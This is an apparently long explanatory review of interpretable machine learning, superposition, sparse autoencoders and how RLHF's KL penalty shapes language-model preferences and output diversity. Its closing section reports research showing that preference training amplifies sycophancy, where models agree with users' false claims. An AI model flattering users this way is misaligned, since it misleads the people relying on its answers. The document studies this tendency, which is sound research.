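Some problems may have no accurate rule that a person could follow. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible cases, and 2 to the power of a million possible yes-or-no rules. A page of 3,000 characters, each chosen from 100 symbols, can express only about 2 to the power of 20,000 texts, so nearly all rules are too long for a page. Real problems are far more orderly than a rule chosen at random, so this count shows only that a short rule is not guaranteed to exist.

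Speech recognition almost certainly has no short rule, since any description of it would have to cover the pronunciation of tens of thousands of words. A good model of it would therefore be too large for anyone to hold in mind (not simulatable), but each of its parts could still have a clear meaning (decomposable), as with a long dictionary whose entries are each clear. A problem's complexity can explain why a good model is large, but not why its parts have no clear meaning.

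### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was judging all trees by those from his own algorithm, which chose a tree's questions by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree. Rudin also counts more models as simple, including generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. For example, the curve for age can show risk falling and then levelling off.

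Rudin's main explanation is noise in the data. When people with the same features have different outcomes, complex models tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, and many simpler models do equally well. In a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could discuss the logistic regression model, so they helped correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

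Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. This explanation fits pictures better than text. Predicting the next word is very noisy, because many words can follow the same sentence, yet simple models are bad at it. Noise helps simple models only if one of them can also come close to the complex model. Rudin's argument includes this as a separate condition, and language seems not to meet it.

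Even for tables of data, how well an interpretable model performs relative to an opaque one depends on which interpretable model one chooses. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, on seven data sets. It uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844, the paper's own method 0.878, and XGBoost 0.942. The paper's method is a neural network designed to have interpretable features. The best interpretable model came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven data sets. Whether these results show a trade-off between interpretability and performance depends partly on whether one accepts that network as interpretable.

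Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance to make predictions for new tables from labelled examples. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses one to build a linear rule for each case. The method fits a single rule to the whole table, finds training rows similar to the new case, and fits a correction to those rows. The contributions of the features, plus a baseline, add up exactly to the score. Across 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the opaque foundation model it used, and in 266 of them it beat CatBoost, a boosted-tree program.

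*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces only the final layer of a tabular foundation model, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. On 55 data sets, the modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models. A reader can see which training cases influenced a prediction, but at an earlier step an opaque network still helps determine which cases count as similar.

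Interpretability can also have drawbacks besides lower accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took much longer to train. They did not test any black-box models, so their results do not directly show whether interpretable models are less accurate than black-box ones. Lipton mentions that people can also manipulate a rule they understand. For example, a borrower can improve a credit score by asking for a higher credit limit, without becoming more likely to repay.

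The evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is strong for noisy tabular data with meaningful columns, such as credit records. It is much weaker for images, sound and text, although *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that some image classifiers that compare images with known cases were as accurate as unconstrained ones.

### Training language models to be interpretable

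If the loss doesn't make a model interpretable, developers can try to build interpretability into training another way. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who trained transformers, the networks behind most language models, with most of the weights set to zero. After each training step, the algorithm kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, and it kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, which had fewer than 1% of their weights left, each neuron received input from far fewer others. The researchers could then isolate the small set of connections responsible for a particular ability and confirm by experiment that the ability depended on them.

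For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the network easier to understand but worse at its task. Larger models reduced this trade-off, achieving the same performance with simpler mechanisms. But training models this way takes substantially more computing power than usual, and it has been hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the leading language models have many thousands of times more.

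Constraining one part of a network can also shift complexity to another part. Barez and colleagues report that an activation function designed to give each neuron a single meaning worked for many neurons, but the network also packed many features into weakly active neurons, and a later step amplified these.

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs add a layer of named concepts just before the output. The score of each possible next word is then the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder. For example, a score of 6 for "goal" might consist of 4 from "football", 1.5 from "match reports" and 0.5 that no concept accounts for. To train their model, Steerling-8B, they first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them.

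Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with the effect of less training. In a better test, Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly. This loss did not grow with scale, while the models' scores on the company's measures of interpretability improved. The concept layer also requires labelling, which ordinary training does not.

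The guarantee covers how the concepts affect the next word, but not how the rest of the network determines which concepts are present. Madsen and colleagues also warn that a concept can carry information not reflected in its name. In their example, a concept named "sports" also encodes gender. The contribution reported for that concept would be exactly right, but someone checking the model for gender bias would see only "sports".

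## How training shapes a network's internal representations

The concepts in Steerling-8B have names because Guide Labs built them into the model. In an ordinary network, researchers have to work out what each internal unit responds to, which is often a mixture of unrelated things. The loss can be lower for an unreadable network than for a readable one, although so far it has seemed not to distinguish between them.

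### Neurons and features

A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron's output is called its activation. In this section, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a rising pitch in a recording. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) provisionally define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular.

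A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Suppose one neuron in a speech recogniser responds to both the sound "sh" and the hum of a car engine. A developer who sees the neuron active can't tell which of the two is present. Switching it off to stop the recogniser from relying on engine noise would also damage its transcription of "ship".

In the loan-scoring network whose two neurons hold d + m and d − m, both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both debt and missed payments. But the network has as many neurons as features, so d and m can be recovered exactly, as half the sum and half the difference of the two neurons' values. In superposition, by contrast, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The dimensions are the separate numbers the network can store at one step, usually one per neuron, and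 a feature's direction is the pattern of changes it makes to those numbers.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a network has to report whether each of two features is present, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Each is present with probability 0.1, independently of the other. All the information has to pass through a single number, h, and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

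The network could use h to represent only the first feature. Its best constant output for the second is then 0.1, which gives an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

Alternatively, the two features could change h in opposite directions, +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The network then outputs the first feature by applying a rectifier to h and the second by applying one to −h.

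| Features present | Probability | h | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.09 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.09 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

This network fails only when both features are present, so its expected squared error is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Without the rectifier, the outputs would be h and −h. Whenever only one feature was present, the output for the absent one would be −1 instead of 0, and the expected error would be 0.20.

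The advantage of sharing a dimension shrinks as the features become more common. If each feature is present with probability p, the loss is 2p² when they share the dimension and p(1 − p) when one is dropped. These losses are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 1/2, the loss is 0.50 with sharing and 0.25 with dropping. If training can also adjust the scale of the outputs and add a constant to them, sharing keeps some advantage up to p = 1/2.

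The two loan networks had identical losses, but here the network whose single dimension has a clear meaning has more than four times the loss of the one that mixes two features. With a second dimension, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. Training therefore favors mixing because it minimizes the loss over a limited class of models, even though the data contain no errors.

The result also depends on how much each feature matters. Suppose the loss multiplies errors on the second feature by a weight I. Dropping that feature then gives a loss of 0.09 × I, and sharing gives a loss of 0.01 × (1 + I), so sharing is better only if I is above 1/8.

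### Toy models with more features

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features and recover them. Each feature was either absent, with a value of zero, or present, with a random value between 0 and 1. The loss gave some features more weight than others. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

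Linear networks, which had no rectifier, always stored only the most important features, and only as many as they had dimensions.

In a further experiment with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered. The best arrangement switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, having both features share the dimension, and giving the second feature the whole dimension. Larger networks have much more room for sharing, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

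Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the abrupt changes by treating dimensions as a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The dot product W_i · W_j measures how far two directions overlap. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

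When the loss is at its minimum, moving a little capacity between features that share dimensions does not reduce it. Some features are important enough to get a whole dimension, while the least important get none. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is present with probability p and is then equally likely to be +1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing requires p below 1/3. At p = 0.1, features above a certain importance get a full dimension, those with less than two ninths of that importance get none, and those in between share.

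This suggests a link between opacity and group disparity. A distinction between sounds that matters only in non-native speech affects a twentieth of the recordings, so it contributes little to the average loss. A network with too few dimensions might leave the distinction out or store it where other features interfere. The toy models make this plausible, but neither paper tests it on groups of people.

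If features interfere because they share neurons, extra neurons should help even when the number of weights stays the same. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues tested this on a logical task in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2026). The inputs formed eight sets of four, and the right answer was "yes" if all four inputs in at least one set were on. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Kong and colleagues then split each neuron into two, divided its connections between them and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each set of inputs together and to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random.

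The loss and the data stayed the same, so these gains come from the change in model class. Splitting neurons also improved small image classifiers, but Kong and colleagues did not test language models.

### Superposition in language models

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, and many neurons in language models are polysemantic. But neurons can mix features even when a network has enough dimensions for all of them, as in the loan network. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks with at least as many neurons as features.

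The toy models also assume that each feature corresponds to a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this claim is too vague to refute when made about features in general, so researchers should test it for one named feature at a time. Barez and colleagues report good evidence for some features and clear counterexamples for others.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

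A network can also have a disorderly structure when it has plenty of capacity. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Each neuron's activations across these positions also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up the skull.

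The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered the networks that generated those parents, changing weights and sometimes adding neurons, to produce the next generation. Users had no set target and chose whatever they found interesting.

To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into standard layers, replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel in the evolved network's picture. The two pictures look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output.

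Kumar and colleagues call the second structure a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network stores one idea, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, in several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that training towards a specific objective tends to produce such representations.

Kumar and colleagues tested the difference with weight sweeps, which move one weight through a range of values, keep all the others fixed and redraw the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, sweeps distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. The researchers chose the published examples to be typical but favorable to both networks, and they released the full set.

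Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network is orderly along other axes, as the mixed loan network is. They re-expressed the activations along their main directions of variation and moved many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways.

### Is the fixed objective to blame?

The comparison is weak evidence about what causes the disorder, because the two networks differ in more than their objectives. NEAT starts with small networks and adds to them gradually, whereas the trained network was full-sized from the start. The order of learning also differed, since symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did.

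Human selection is another confound in the weight sweeps. Users chose among randomly altered copies of earlier networks, so a network was more likely to have descendants if random changes to it produced attractive pictures. A weight sweep tests for much the same property, which the pixel loss did not reward. The evolved network may therefore do well on the sweeps partly because people had selected for this property for generations.

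Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT without human selection and gave it Picbreeder images as explicit targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent. But the experiment removed human selection and added a target at the same time, and a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one.

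The networks are also tiny, and each learns a single image. A network trained on thousands of skulls might benefit from storing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues suggest training such a network but leave open whether more examples would unify the representation or fracture it further.

For language models, the evidence is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Separate internal procedures for stationery and animals would explain this, but so would a single unreliable procedure. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but this isn't enough to tell whether its internal structure had improved.

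### A penalty for irregular representations

A better test of the objective would keep gradient descent and the data and change only what training minimises. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, come close to this. Two of the four researchers, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the skull paper. Their method adds a second network, the unified factored organiser (UFO), which learns to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. The main network then minimises

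task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so they receive a smaller penalty. A pattern that is the same on both sides of a butterfly, for example, takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated halves.

The method needs some safeguards. The main network could reduce the reconstruction error by shrinking all its activations towards zero, so Sheppard and colleagues rescale them before compression. The compressor could also adapt to irregular patterns instead of discouraging them, so they train it only on the activations it already reconstructs best. They start the penalty at zero and raise it gradually to give the main network time to begin learning its task.

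Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder. With ordinary training, the neurons' patterns were irregular and often ignored the butterfly's symmetry. In the successful runs with the penalty, more neurons were symmetric and some showed the butterfly's main shape. The results varied with the random starting point, and the penalised networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The researchers judged the improvement by eye, so its size is uncertain.

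In the other experiment, a small transformer learned division modulo 97, in which x/y is the number z for which y × z leaves a remainder of x when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. On this task, networks often fit the training problems quickly but solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. In one ordinary run, the network fitted 99% of the training problems within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to solve 99% of the others.

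The table gives the median number of steps, over eight runs, to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. All the runs used weight decay. The penalties in the table apply to the network's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another.

| Penalty | Median steps | Runs that succeeded within 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
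| Compressor learns from its best reconstructions | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Compressor learns from everything | 38,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Random compressor that never learns | No median | 1 of 8 |

The best version was about twelve times faster than weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the same penalty cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a factor of about 114, although two of the eight runs never succeeded. In another version, which compressed a whole layer's attention weights for one problem at a time, even a random compressor made learning about three times faster, so some of the benefit comes from forcing the activations into a simpler form, whether or not the compressor has learned anything about them.

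Training the compressor adds computation to each step, so the number of steps alone does not measure the total computation. The fastest version also needs a fixed place for every possible problem, which is feasible for 9,312 division problems but not for ordinary language. The researchers tuned the settings by trial and error and have tried the method only on small networks.

Within those limits, this is good evidence that the objective produced the effect. The training problems, the network and the task loss were the same, and adding a term greatly changed how soon the network learned a general rule. It is weaker evidence about opacity, because faster generalisation doesn't show that people can understand what the network learned. Sheppard and colleagues note that a high-quality representation could still be alien to humans. The result also doesn't show that the fixed target caused the disorder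 in the skull network, since the penalised networks had a fixed target too.

### Networks with few connections

The transformers described earlier, with most of their weights set to zero, are trained with the usual log-loss but belong to a different class of models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained them on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Because each neuron has so few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

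The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

The circuit for closing quotations has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, so they probably contribute to other computations.

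Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is unusually strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict an error they had not yet seen.

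They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives broader support, finding that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also report early work on explaining an existing model. They leave that model unchanged and train a sparse model alongside it, with added layers that translate between the two models' activations. The aim is to let researchers study the sparse model as a stand-in.

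### Reading a finished network

Sparse autoencoders also leave the original model unchanged. Each is a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It is trained to minimise its reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many entries at once. Researchers then name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. Like the UFO, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, but its errors don't affect the model under study.

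In the two-feature example, a sparse autoencoder could separate the features by learning one entry for positive h and another for negative h. It could not identify the cases where both features are present, because h is 0 in those cases and also when neither is present, and analyzing a network after training can't restore information the network has lost.

Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from language models. According to Barez and colleagues, many of these features have clearer meanings than single neurons do, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour. But when researchers train a second autoencoder on the same activations with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features reappear. Common features with clear meanings reappear more often than rare ones. Different sets of features can also reconstruct the same activations about equally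 well, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are the units the model uses.

Another fault is feature absorption, where a specific entry takes over some of the cases a general one should cover. For example, an entry for words that start with "s" may stay inactive for "short" because a separate entry for that word activates instead. Someone checking a bank's model could miss women in one profession if an entry that seemed to represent "female applicant" stayed inactive for them.

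When researchers already know which concept they want to find, a probe often works better than a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect the concept in a model's activations. The main reason to use a sparse autoencoder is to discover concepts that nobody has thought of, which a probe can't do because it needs labels.

Finding a concept in a model with either tool doesn't establish that the model relies on it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* treats the concept's presence and the model's reliance on it as separate claims. A probe might detect gender in a loan model's activations even if no later step uses it. To find out whether the model uses gender, a researcher has to alter that part of the activations and check whether the loan decisions change.

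## Preference training in language models

The objectives in earlier sections mostly score a model's output against a known answer, such as a transcript, a label or the next word of a text. Many requests to a language model have no single right answer, so developers add a training stage that uses people's comparisons of its answers. This stage's objective can exaggerate people's preferences or override them, even when the comparisons contain no errors.

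### Rewards and the penalty for change

The usual method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores.

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the share of raters who prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

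e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Suppose people ask the model to suggest a drink, and 60% of raters prefer "coffee" to "tea". An accurate reward model then scores coffee higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

If training maximised the average score and nothing else, the model would suggest coffee every time. A 51:49 preference would have the same result, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage. Its main purpose is to stop training from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Training then maximises

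average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. Both averages run over the trained model's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best probabilities, consider moving a little probability from tea to coffee. This raises the average score in proportion to 0.41, the difference in scores. It also changes the penalty, in proportion to β times the difference between the two values of ln(π/π_ref). At the maximum the two effects cancel, which gives

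π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for any number of answers. In the example, training multiplies the reference model's odds of coffee over tea by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model suggests coffee.

| β | Reference model suggests coffee 50% of the time | Reference model suggests coffee 10% of the time |
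|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

With a neutral reference model, the trained model reproduces the raters' 60:40 preference for coffee over tea only when β is 1. The split becomes 69:31 at β = 0.5 and about 98:2 at β = 0.1. If the reference model suggests tea 90% of the time and β is 1, the trained model still suggests tea 86% of the time. No single β reproduces the raters' split with both reference models. A value of 0.156 would give 60% coffee with the tea-favoring reference, but 93% with the neutral one.

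The reward model in this example matches the raters exactly. The formula treats each request separately, lets the model use any probabilities and assumes that training finds the true maximum. The distortion therefore comes from the quantity that training computes for a single request, not from averaging over requests, the class of models or the optimiser. The bank's cut-off exaggerated the difference between its two groups in a similar way.

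*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80:20 preference becomes a 99.9999% probability of the majority's answer. In practice, training stops short of the maximum, and the scale of the scores matters as much as β, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than it predicts the percentages in a released model.

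### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues focus on the influence of the reference model. They call the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, preference collapse. Multiplying a number that small by e^(r/β) usually leaves it small, so the raters' opinion of that answer hardly matters. Their β multiplies the penalty, as it does here, but they treat the score divided by β as the raters' true preference. The bias they measure therefore comes only from the reference model and excludes the sharpening from 60:40 to 98:2.

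To see how common the extreme case is, they generated two answers to each of many prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two openly available language models. The reference model very often gave nearly all the probability in a pair to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that answer length may be the cause. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if every token has a probability of 0.5, ten extra tokens make an answer about a thousand times less likely. This weakens the connection with minority opinions, since a long answer can be improbable because there are many ways to word it, even if the model often expresses the same opinion in other words.

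To remedy this, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty so that training maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y). The average of −ln π(y) is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The probabilities that maximise this objective are proportional to e^(r(y)), which gives 60:40 for coffee and tea regardless of the reference model. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other regulariser achieves this match, apart from variants whose extra terms don't affect the solution.

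Without a reference model, nothing keeps the answers in ordinary language. Most sequences of tokens are nonsense, and reward models aren't trained to score them. With OPT-1.3B, the new objective led to a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step.) Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to answers whose reference probability is above a threshold, and keep a KL penalty for the rest.

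The revised method brought the trained model's preferences closer to the reward model's, but a large gap remained. The divergence between them, which would be zero for a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B, improvements of about 29% and 41%. In Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. Entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the regulariser is meant to raise it.

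Slocum and colleagues keep the KL penalty but split it into two components. One favours answers with a high reference probability, and the other favours entropy. If the entropy has its own weight α, the best probabilities for two answers are

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α),

where p is the share of raters who prefer the answer. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model suggests coffee 60% of the time with the neutral reference and 55% with the one that favours tea. Both figures are close to the raters' 60%, which no single β could achieve.

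In tests with Mistral-7B, this method produced more varied stories than standard training and made the model more likely to solve a difficult mathematics problem when it had several attempts. Quality fell when α was large, so the best settings lay between standard training and exact proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in their training data is one reason for the fall. Raters disagreed in 37% of comparisons, and if much of that disagreement is random error, favouring the majority helps to remove it.

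Xiao and colleagues want models to reproduce disagreement among raters only for requests that have no single correct answer. If 40% of raters preferred a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that gave that answer 40% of the time would be worse than one that always gave the majority's answer.

### Why answers become uniform

Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. both argue that the KL penalty suppresses less common answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports that view. In its experiments, diversity kept declining without a KL penalty, and the penalty preserved some of it.

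The formula largely reconciles these positions. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, so a penalty preserves more diversity than no penalty. But when the penalty is weak, the model that maximizes the objective concentrates on a narrow range of answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens with either of the two standard forms of KL divergence. The valid complaint against the penalty is that β alone controls both how closely the model follows its reference and how widely it spreads its answers.

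A rival explanation starts with the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar and predictable text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

r(y) = true quality + t × ln π_ref(y) + noise,

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under a model trained only to predict text, and t is the weight that raters give to typicality. To estimate t, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public data set. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same rating for correctness. The more typical answer tended to have a higher rating for helpfulness, and the estimates of t were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality.

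Putting this reward into the RLHF formula gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + t/β) × e^(true quality/β).

Suppose coffee and tea are equally good suggestions, and the reference model suggests coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%. Without typicality bias, the trained model would keep that split. With t = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the model suggests coffee 94% of the time. The calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because the researchers estimated t from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Typical answers may also be clearer or better organised than equally correct alternatives, in which case raters have good reason to prefer them.

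Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as a cause in the data, but its effect depends on t/β. With β = 1, training on the same raters' comparisons would produce only 65% coffee. The bias in the comparisons and the weak penalty produce the result together, so, as in the speech recogniser's two-by-two experiment, there is no unique way to divide it between the data and the objective.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced it. DPO fits the RLHF formula directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Because it introduces the raters' preferences and the new objective at the same time, either could have caused the drop, and knowing the stage at which diversity fell doesn't identify the cause.

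Some of the lost variety can be recovered without further training. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer, its creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so the trained model must still be able to produce the alternatives. Asking for the probabilities may add little, though, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once worked about as well.

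### Agreeing with users' mistakes

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false, often increases after preference training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the increase to a bias in raters' choices that optimisation amplifies. Their β multiplies the reward, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. Their β of 10 corresponds to 0.1 in the earlier convention, which the examples below keep.

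Suppose a user makes a false claim, the reference model agrees with it in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 60:40. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/β), so the model agrees in 36% of its answers at β = 0.5 and in 94% at β = 0.1. If raters preferred correction by the same margin, agreement would fall to 10% at β = 0.5 and 0.4% at β = 0.1. Training strengthens whichever tendency raters prefer, but it would have no effect here if the reference model never agreed with the claim.

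In general, agreement increases if the average of e^(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing the two average scores. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high scores can dominate the average of e^(r/β). Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and 1% score 1. Agreement then falls from 20% to 19% at β = 1 but rises to 98% at β = 0.1. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

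Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added either a tentative wrong answer from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

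The researchers also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement scored better and decreased on the others. This is nearly true by definition, since the scores determine which answer is kept. The 30% to 40% figure is more informative, although the researchers instructed a model to write both kinds of answer, and spontaneous agreement might score differently.

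Raters may reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is stronger when the person who writes a request also rates the answers. If they are right, developers could reduce the bias by having other people rate the answers.

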